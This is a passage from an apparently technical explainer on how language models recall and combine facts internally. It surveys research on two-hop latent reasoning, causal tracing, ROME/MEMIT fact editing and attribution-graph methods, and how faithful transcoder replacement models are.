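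Suppose the first lookup finishes in the MLP at layer $\ell_1$, attention copies the result to the last position at layer $\ell_c$, and an MLP there performs the second lookup at layer $\ell_2$. The chain requires

$$\ell_1 < \ell_c \le \ell_2$$

The last two can share a layer because attention comes before the MLP. Here are two invented cases in a model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25:

| | Well-known city | Obscure town |
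|---|---|---|
| Model identifies the region | Layer 7 | Layer 16 |
| Region reaches the last position | Layer 12 | Layer 18 |
| Layers that can supply the region's capital | 6–9 and 15–18 | 6–9 |
| Result | Correct at layer 15 | No layer left to supply the capital |

For the obscure town, the model can still answer each question separately. If the prompt names the region, the name is present from layer 0, so layers 6–9 can use it. In the combined question, the name doesn't appear until layer 18, after the only layers that could have used it.

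Another copy of the fact in layers 19–22 would solve the problem. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, would also solve it. Once the model has written the region's name, it processes the name as a new token, starting from layer 0.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, estimate how often this constraint should cause failure. If each fact sat in one random place, half of all pairs would be in the right order. Copies improve the odds. With $k$ copies of each fact at independent random depths, the chain fails only if every copy of the second fact lies below every copy of the first, so the chance of a usable order is

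$$1 - \frac{(k!)^2}{(2k)!}$$

This is 50% for one copy, 83% for two and 95% for three. The depth constraint can therefore explain many failures, but not why a model would never succeed.

### Early intermediates and late answers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the two lookups in six open models without using transcoders. They built 82,020 questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", from the Wikidata database. For each model, they compared questions it answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

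They used a method called Patchscopes to see what a hidden vector represents. They replaced a word in a second prompt, which consists of short descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", with the vector from the two-step prompt. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him.

The table gives the mean layer at which each entity first became readable. The layer for the intermediate entity is measured at the end of "the performer of Imagine", and the layer for the answer is measured at the last word of the prompt.

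| Model | Number of layers | Intermediate, correct cases | Intermediate, failures | Answer, correct cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

The intermediate entity appeared before the final answer in every model, as a serial chain requires. The evidence is weaker for the explanation in the paper's title, that failures happen because the first lookup finishes too late. The first lookup finished later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, and the difference was large only in Llama 3 8B.

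Biran and colleagues could decode the intermediate entity in 41–78% of failures, compared with 46–75% of correct cases. Many of these failures must therefore come from the second lookup or from the transfer between the two lookups.

### Back-patching

Back-patching tests the depth constraint more directly. Biran and colleagues recorded the hidden vector at a late layer, then reran the same prompt and inserted the vector at an earlier layer, at the same token position. In the invented example, this would move the region's representation from layer 18 to layer 5, before the layers that can supply its capital.

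At least one back-patch produced the correct answer in 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position patched. For Llama 3 70B, the rate was about 57% for patches at the end of the first hop and 58% for patches at the last word.

These are best-case figures, because a failure counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of failures would appear fixed. Real pairs are far from independent, and the successful ones clustered. The clustering is better evidence than the overall fix rate, because patches at the last position worked best from upper layers into lower ones, a pattern expected from the depth constraint but not from accidents.

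A successful back-patch also doesn't show what was missing from the original run. The early layers may contain a fact that the late ones lack, or the model may have needed more processing to strengthen a weak signal. Biran and colleagues do not propose back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work.

### Shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model joined two facts, because it may have used a shortcut. Biran and colleagues tried to remove questions with shortcuts by testing each model on two shortened versions of the prompt and discarding the question if the model answered either one correctly. For example, the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" can be shortened to "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" might just be naming a popular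 person. If it gives that answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it might associate the song directly with her.

This filter can also discard examples where the model does combine two lookups. The equivalent prompt for Dallas is "The capital of Dallas is", and a model that answers "Austin" may have retrieved Texas first. The filter also misses memorized answers that depend on the full wording of the question.

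Facts that appear together in training text are another source of shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts about fictional people, putting both facts needed for each question in the same document. The model could then answer some of the two-step questions without writing out the steps. They suggest that this training teaches the model to predict the last entity directly from the first. Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents, so a model may have learned a similar shortcut between them.

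Putting invented facts in separate documents rules out this kind of shortcut. For real facts, the alternative is to replace the intermediate entity, which tests the route on a particular prompt regardless of what the training text contained.

### Joining newly learned facts

For their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without the steps written out. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, in 30 different phrasings.

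Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts, but they did no better than chance on the 243 held-out questions when they had to answer directly. The paper's original title called this failure "The Two-Hop Curse". All four models did well when they wrote out the steps.

In another version, Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the right order by training Llama's layers 0–12 on the first facts and layers 12–24 on the second. They then trained the whole model on two-step questions, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also tried rewarding the model for representing the intermediate entity at layer 10. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

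Llama could sometimes join two facts when one came from its original training. Balesni and colleagues trained it on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked two-step questions about real attributes of Scala, such as who created Nadia's favorite language. Llama recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and answered about 20% of the two-step questions. If it had joined the facts every time it could recall both, it would have answered about 64%, so its actual rate was roughly a third of that. Nadia is fictional, so no earlier document could have linked her to Scala's creator.

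Balesni and colleagues were surprised that models could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. They suggest that the intermediate entity has to be both the answer to the first lookup and the starting point for the second. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce a representation suited to outputting the word "Hay", which may not be suitable for the second lookup.

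Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in 8-layer transformers that they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data contained every single fact, but two-step questions drew on only some of them. Call those the practised facts. The models then faced new two-step questions:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
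|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Eventually perfect |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved later in training |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

The second fact determined the outcome. These models had usually identified the intermediate entity by layer 5, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But when the models learned an unpractised fact from a single question, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only passed it to the output. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer. The map was almost exact for single questions and much less accurate for two-step ones.

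The unpractised fact is thus a real example of the problem with the obscure town's capital, since it is available in layers that the chain has already passed. Zhang and colleagues found two remedies that worked. In one, they trained the upper layers on the same facts in the form of hidden vectors, which substantially improved accuracy. In the other, they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. This "looped" model goes through the same weights twice, so it can look up in the second pass anything it can look up in the first. It generalized to all four kinds of question.

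The table would also explain the result with Nadia and Scala. The second fact was real, and Llama may have used it in many indirect questions during its original training. In the fully invented pairs, the second fact had never served as a second step. Balesni and colleagues tested mixed pairs only with the invented fact first, so reversing the order would be a good test. If the explanation is right, a model should fail when a real first fact leads to an invented second one.

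Joining the two lookups depends on the form of the intermediate entity's representation as well as its depth. Zhang and colleagues replaced the intermediate entity's vector with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this swap made the models answer incorrectly. Later it did not, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. The models had apparently learned one representation per entity that any lookup could use. Llama may have lacked such a representation for newly learned names, even though its facts were in the right layers.

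### Longer chains

On questions with more than two steps, the answer can become readable before the intermediate entities. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions, the intermediate entity became readable first, as Biran and colleagues had found. In Llama 3, it became readable at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6.

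If the model completed the steps strictly in order, the final answer could not appear before the intermediate ones. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, across several positions, and that later attention layers select among them. An answer that appears this early would be something like a guess, perhaps based on the last few words of the question, since a question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, although the four-step result held up after the researchers' filtering.

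### Two-step questions in newer models

The clearest evidence of a chain beyond the Dallas prompt comes from Anthropic's later models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a transcoder. For each word in the vocabulary and each layer, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later in the text, on average over a thousand texts.

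When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time using a random replacement from the same category. The new answer became the most likely one in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

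The spider direction might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared it with swapping the answers themselves, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier. The model thus used "spider" before it had computed the number of legs, which is hard to reconcile with two signals that meet only at the output.

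They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected. Performance on open-ended trivia questions also fell, so the damage was not specific to joining facts, and the swaps are better evidence that these directions play a role in joining them.

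Scores alone suggest that newer models can follow longer chains. *Think Fast* (2026), which tests frontier models without written reasoning, reports that the best reliably track data over five or six hops. But retrieving each link from memory can be much harder than following links in a prompt. Llama 3 8B joined some of Balesni and colleagues' pairs of invented facts when both facts were in the prompt, but none when it had learned the two separately.

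### One clean example and a low average

The data from Liu and colleagues show how often models fail to join facts they know. These are the shares of questions answered correctly when the model also got every single-step question right:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% of 531 | 27% of 499 | 19% of 220 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% of 1,029 | 41% of 807 | 41% of 672 |

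Some of the correct answers probably came from shortcuts, so the rate of real composition may be lower. These results are still consistent with the Dallas graph. If a model joins facts 90% of the time when both are familiar and 10% of the time otherwise, and 30% of the questions are familiar, its average is 34%. A researcher who picks a familiar question will still usually find a working chain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their published examples are cases where the method succeeded, which makes those examples even more likely to show a clean circuit.

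Gemma's graphs for questions about US state capitals nearly always contained the intermediate entity, possibly because these facts are so well known. Training text also mentions the capitals in many indirect ways, as in "the state's capital" after a sentence about Texas, so a model is trained to find the capital of a state it has had to infer. It gets much less of this training for the birthplace of a minor singer's husband, even if it can give the birthplace when asked about him by name.

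## Where a fact sits in the network

The depth constraint treats a fact as available in some layers and missing from others. But "where a fact is" can mean several things. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which a model completes with "Paris":

- Storage concerns the weights. Which of the model's trained numbers would have to change for it to put the tower in another city?
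- Writing concerns one run of the model. At which layer and token position does information about Paris enter the residual stream?
- Readout concerns the answer. At which layer and position does the model turn that information into a higher logit for "Paris"?

An attribution graph shows where the model writes and reads out a fact on one prompt. It reveals little about where the fact is stored, because its nodes are activations and the model's weights appear only indirectly. If an attention head's weights converted a representation of the Eiffel Tower into "Paris", the graph would show an edge from an Eiffel Tower feature to the output, with no node for the lookup.

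### Causal tracing and ROME

The best-known attempt to find where a model stores facts came three years before attribution graphs. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. On the normal run, the researchers record the hidden state at every layer and position. The model answers "Seattle".
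2. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. On the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded state, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

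A restored state contains everything that earlier layers wrote, so restoring it doesn't show which layer did the lookup. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. The low states apparently need processing by the middle MLP layers to have an effect. The researchers proposed that each middle MLP layer reads a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of it, and that attention later copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

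They tested this by editing weights with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes the second matrix $W$ of one MLP layer, which maps the neurons' activations $k$ to the layer's output $v = Wk$. It treats the matrix as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $v$ is a value that encodes what the model knows about it. To insert a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, ROME computes

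$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes how keys are distributed in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Any other key receives part of the same change, depending on how similar it is to $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, a subject whose key had a dot product of 0.1 with the Eiffel Tower's would receive 10% of the change.

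The key is the activation at the subject's last token, averaged over various short random texts placed before the subject. The value is an output vector found by searching for one that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general representation of what the subject is. Because the search tunes the vector to how later layers process it, a successful edit shows that those layers respond to such a vector, but not that the edited layer held the original fact.

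After ROME edited a fact in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard test, compared with 99.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The better evidence for ROME is that its edits also worked when the prompt was reworded and left answers about other subjects mostly unchanged. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several MLP layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Enrichment and extraction

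Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves after the model has looked it up. In GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, they blocked the last position from attending to selected words over a range of layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about what is being asked before it receives information about the subject.

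By then, the state at the subject's last token contains much more than the answer needs. For "Iron Man", the words it most strongly suggests include "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". To measure this, Geva and colleagues took the 50 words that each state most strongly suggested and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers. In GPT-2 XL, cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

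Attention then extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for. In 68.2% of cases, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position promoted the model's eventual answer more strongly than any other word. For MLP layers, the figure was 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so the attention heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent attribute.

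Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone connected the subject's words to the answer for about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. They estimated this from raw word embeddings, so it only approximates what the head does with the enriched state. Still, it suggests that attention weights store part of some facts, which fits the direct edge from the Michael Jordan features to "basketball" in 18L.

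Theoretical work also gives no reason to favour MLP layers. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats both attention and MLP weights as the kind of associative memory that ROME assumes. It proves that the number of facts these memories can hold grows in proportion to their number of parameters, and that a single attention layer followed by an MLP can perfectly solve a synthetic recall task. A trained model could therefore divide its facts between attention and MLP weights in many ways.

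The lookup can be hard to locate even within the MLP layers. In Pythia-2.8B, early attention combines an athlete's first name and surname at the last token of the name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then make the athlete's sport progressively easier to read from the residual stream. Researchers who tried to reverse-engineer this step could not reduce it to particular neurons, or even to one layer. They suspect it has little interpretable structure, because knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so nothing in training favors a neatly organized table. A transcoder feature for an athlete can show that the lookup succeeded, but not how the neurons did it.

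### The same two sites in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs broadly agree with these accounts. In Gemma's graph for the Dallas prompt, the Texas features are active at "Dallas" and the "say a capital" features are active at "is". 18L has a feature for the full name "Michael Jordan" as early as layer 1.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, provide evidence from many more prompts. They used Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B to make transcoder graphs for the first 1,000 facts in CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of short factual statements. After pruning, about half of the features were at the last token of the prompt, and more than 75% were at either that token or the last token of the subject's name. Features at the subject were concentrated in early layers, and those at the end of the prompt were concentrated in middle to late layers. These counts don't measure the features'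 influence, but the pattern matches enrichment at the subject followed by readout at the end.

The graphs are less precise about depth, especially when they use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because a CLT feature appears in the graph at the layer where it reads, not at the layers where it writes. Suppose the real model recognizes the Eiffel Tower at layer 4, and its MLPs in layers 8–11 add most of the information about Paris. A CLT can reproduce all of this with one feature at layer 4:

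| Layers to which the feature writes | Support for "Paris" per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 8–11 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

In this invented example, the graph shows a single node at layer 4, although 86% of the support for "Paris" enters the residual stream in layers 8–11. The node is at layer 4 because the model had enough information by then to predict those later writes. To find where the feature writes, a researcher would have to check its decoder vectors layer by layer, and even these describe the transcoder's approximation of the model's computation. A per-layer transcoder would show each write at its own layer.

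### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

Friedman and Song (2026) combine fact editing with attribution graphs in *Circuit-Diff*. To find the features that carry a fact, they change the fact with MEMIT and look for features whose role changes, instead of reading labels. In their main example, they edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and made graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit.

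They used the same CLT, with 426,000 features, for both graphs. If they had trained a new one on the edited model, its features would no longer have corresponded to the old ones. For each feature at each token, they compared its activation before the edit, $a_n^{(A)}$, with its activation afterwards, $a_n^{(B)}$:

$$\delta_n = \frac{a_n^{(B)} - a_n^{(A)}}{\max\left(a_n^{(A)}, a_n^{(B)}\right)}$$

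A $\delta_n$ of 1 means that the feature was silent before the edit, and −1 means that it was silent afterwards. A feature whose activation falls from 4 to 3 gets −0.25. They then ranked the features by $|\delta_n|$ times the change in influence, measuring influence on "Paris" in the original graph and on "Rome" in the edited one.

Activations change for many reasons, so Friedman and Song also needed an estimate of the noise. They ran the original and edited models on prompts about other subjects with the same relation and original answer, such as other places in Paris. The edit should not affect these prompts. They kept only features whose activation changed by more than 99% of the changes there. Over 500 different edits, the filter made a large difference:

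| Criterion | Gained features, share of the edited graph | Lost features, share of the original graph |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rose or fell | 96.2% | 48.2% |
| Silent before or after the edit | 94.4% | 27.2% |
| Change large enough to pass the filter | 14.0% | 3.2% |

Without the filter, nearly every feature in the edited graph counts as gained, so a raw list of changes would not help much in finding the features that carry a fact.

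#### From Paris to Rome

The lost features in the Eiffel Tower example were mainly at the final position, in layers 15–25, with some at the words "in the". The highest-ranked lost feature promotes French word pieces and responds to text about the Grand Palais in Paris. Another responds to the Louvre. The gained features formed two bands, one at the subject's last token in layers 7–10 and one at the final position in late layers.

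Several of the new features cover more about Rome than its name. One promotes "Caesar" and "legion", another responds to Romulus and Remus, and a third responds to rival popes in Rome and Avignon. The lost features included one for the French Revolution. An Italy feature also became active at the subject's last token in layer 17, so the edit changed the model's representation of the tower as well as its final output.

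The same arrangement appeared when Friedman and Song changed the Taj Mahal's religion from Islam to Christianity and the developer of the Pentium II from Intel to Microsoft. Features for Protestant churches replaced one for "Shah" and "Allah". On the Pentium prompt, one of the new features responds to documentation for Transact-SQL, Microsoft's database language.

#### What the early band can show

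MEMIT changed the MLP weights in layers 3–10, the range that Friedman and Song had chosen with the help of causal tracing. Writing new information there would probably create new features in layers 7–10 wherever Gemma kept the original fact, so these features are weak evidence that it stored the Eiffel Tower's location in those layers.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the second-ranked new feature is at layer 7 and has no clear meaning. It was among the top features in 12 of 25 edits on mostly unrelated subjects, and Friedman and Song suggest that it reflects MEMIT's intervention rather than any particular fact. By contrast, the top-ranked lost feature, which promotes French word pieces, recurred only in edits of other French facts.

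The lost features are no better as evidence about storage, because a transcoder feature responds to an MLP layer's input, while MEMIT changes the weights that produce the layer's output. On the same prompt, the input to layer 3 is the same as before the edit. Every feature through layer 3 keeps its old activation, and the change in that layer's output goes into an error node.

A feature that recognizes the Eiffel Tower can also stay active in the later edited layers, since the prompt still names the tower. If the feature helped write "Paris" before the edit, the frozen CLT still attributes that write to it, and the error nodes cancel the difference. The features most closely connected with the original store could therefore be among those that remain. The late response to "Paris", which is readout, disappears.

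The graph scores fit this explanation. On the edited prompts, the replacement score, which counts only paths free of error nodes, fell by a median of about 0.3. The more lenient completeness score fell by about 0.06, and neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects. Training the CLT further on the edited model barely helped, but that training stopped after only 100 steps because the edit had hardly affected the CLT's accuracy on general text.

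Friedman and Song made all their edits in layers 3–10, so editing a different range of layers would be a simple control. If the early band moved with the edit, it would reflect where MEMIT writes. If it stayed in layers 7–10, that would suggest that part of Gemma's normal processing of the subject happens there.

#### Patching the selected features

The comparison may still find features that help produce the answers, even though it can't locate the original store. To test this, Friedman and Song used constrained patching to change groups of features in the unedited model. Activating the gained features should raise the new answer, and suppressing the lost ones should lower the old answer. They compared the top 5% of features on each side with an equal number chosen only for high influence on the corresponding answer.

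The table shows the results for 24 edits. The values are centred logits (the answer's logit minus the average logit of all words), so a change that raises every word's logit equally counts as zero.

| Test | *Circuit-Diff* features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no noise filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with filter | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no noise filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
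| Lower the old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The method is clearly better at producing the new answer but no better at suppressing the old one, and with the filter it does worse. This is partly because the selected features overlap heavily with the most influential ones. Suppression is also easier, as the results with random features in the state swaps showed.

The researchers measured each group at its most effective strength and patching range, so the results are a best case for both methods. Single features rarely had much effect.

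### Whether location predicts where to edit

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, including some in layers 1–3 and 16–20. The researchers edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement:

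$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

For example, if an edit raises the new answer's probability from 2% to 90%, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. They then calculated how much of the variation in this score they could explain with the choice of layer, the tracing result for that fact and layer, or both together.

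| Information used to predict success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the edited layer was known, the tracing result added almost nothing to predictions of edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

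These figures need some caution because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last. With so little difference between most layers, even a perfect map of storage could not have predicted much. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, as well as erasing and strengthening facts instead of replacing them. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2%.

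Even that small gain came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which they trained the model to answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name. Editing the same early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Suppose layers 5–9 each add 1 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome", for a total of 5. If an edit at layer 15 adds 8 to "Rome", the model answers "Rome" by a margin of 3, even though layers 5–9 still store everything they did about Paris. ROME's search for an effective output vector would readily find such an override, as long as enough layers remain to act on it.

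A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the fact. This undermines ROME as a test of where facts are stored, though causal tracing may still be right about which states carry the information during a run. Hase and colleagues also treat tracing and editing as ways to answer different questions.

### Later evidence on tracing and editing

The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for examining and editing facts, traces the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in". The weights were the same each time, so these layers can't all be the one place where the model stores the fact. The model uses the fact differently in each prompt.

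Other work since 2023 has mostly supported Hase and colleagues, with some exceptions:

- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites confirmation in further models and chooses editing layers from gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each layer.
- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing scores and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33 because editing also worked well in layers with low tracing scores.
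- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small advantage for layers chosen by tracing in Gemma 3. Edits there succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the last three layers. On a stricter test of whether edits carried over to related questions, the figures were 75.0% and 70.9%, though the last three layers did better on the corresponding test of side effects.

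The Gemma 3 comparison is a weak test, because Hase and colleagues had already found that the last layer is an unusually bad place for ROME edits. The LLaDA result is more interesting, but it compares the profile of whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked the harder question of whether tracing could pick the right layer for an individual fact.

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to select six neighbouring MLP layers in each model. In Qwen3, the layer with the largest tracing effect moved from 8 to 14 after instruction tuning. The base and instruction-tuned versions may well store most facts in the same weights, so this could be another change in how the model uses facts rather than where it stores them.

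### Edits chosen from a transcoder graph

Transcoder graphs might do better than causal tracing because they pick out individual features instead of whole layers. *SCAN* uses these features to edit facts. For each fact, Liu and colleagues make a graph for the old answer, prune it, and keep the features active at the subject's last token. They then adjust those features' decoder vectors until the model gives the new answer, and add the resulting difference to the model's activations, leaving its weights unchanged. On a new prompt, the method applies a saved edit if the features in the prompt's graph overlap enough with those of the edited fact.

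After 1,000 edits to Gemma-2-2B, *SCAN* produced the new answer on all edited CounterFact prompts and 89% of rephrased ones, and scored 92% on preserving other facts. MEMIT scored 5% or less on all three measures. AlphaEdit, a newer method that also changes weights, scored 55%, 18% and 33% respectively.

*SCAN*'s advantage could come from its separate storage and its way of recognizing prompts, so these results don't show that the graph found better places to edit. *SCAN* stores each edit separately and retrieves it when needed, so its edits are less likely to damage one another than a thousand changes to the same weight matrices. GRACE, another method that leaves the original weights unchanged, also got 100% on the edited prompts, though it almost never generalized to rephrased ones.

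A smaller experiment shows why the subject's last token is useful for recognition. Liu and colleagues measured how many features a prompt shared with a rephrased version and with a prompt about a different subject, using Jaccard overlap. These are the averages for Gemma:

| Features compared | Rephrased prompt | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
| All features in the pruned graph | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Only those at the subject's last token | 0.51 | 0.15 |

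With all features included, a prompt was slightly more similar to a prompt about a different person than to its own paraphrase. Many features represent the kind of answer, such as the language features that are active on any question about a person's mother tongue. At the subject's last token, the prompt was clearly more similar to its paraphrase.

Liu and colleagues conclude that this position is the main location of information specific to the edited fact, but the overlap only shows that the position identifies the subject. Features that recognize a person would produce the same overlap even if the model retrieved that person's mother tongue somewhere else.

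A direct test would apply *SCAN*'s editing procedure to the features selected from the graph and to equally many active features in other layers or positions, storing and retrieving the edits in the same way. It would follow Hase and colleagues in comparing the results fact by fact, because a site where edits work well on average may be unrelated to where a particular fact is located. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for transcoder circuits.

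## How far the graphs match the model

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt is one of these, so its clean circuit doesn't show how often recall is this easy to trace. Patel and colleagues partly address this with 100 questions about capitals, which covered every US state whether or not its graph was easy to read. But a readable graph can still be wrong about the model, because its features belong to a transcoder that only approximates the MLP layers.

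### Whether the copy reacts like the original

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for 18L matched the model's top prediction on only about half of the test prompts, but these prompts were harder than ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that 18L completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, because the rest are too easy to be informative. The Michael Jordan prompt would qualify, at 65%, but a prompt that 18L completed with 98% confidence, as Haiku does the Dallas prompt, would be excluded. The CLT may therefore match 18L on more than half of prompts about famous facts.

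The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model because the error nodes make up the difference. A fairer test is whether it also responds to changes in the same way, which Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They measured this in three ways.

The first test removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the original model's output changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

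Second, they compared the influence of one feature on another with the measured effect of removing the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. Some of this agreement is automatic, because each intervention covered three layers and constrained patching guarantees that the graph's direct edges hold within that range.

Third, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects pointed in roughly the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The two models diverged further with every layer, and the error in the size of the effect grew much faster than the error in its direction.

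Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors cause much of the error in size. If a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which shrinks everything else in the stream. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to changes were slightly less faithful.

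In a recall circuit, short steps are more trustworthy than long ones. The edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" can span a few layers at a single token, while the whole path from "Dallas" to the output runs through most of the model. The graph therefore shows which features take part more reliably than how much each contributes. In particular, the edge weights are not a trustworthy measure of the size of the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

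### Where error nodes interrupt a path

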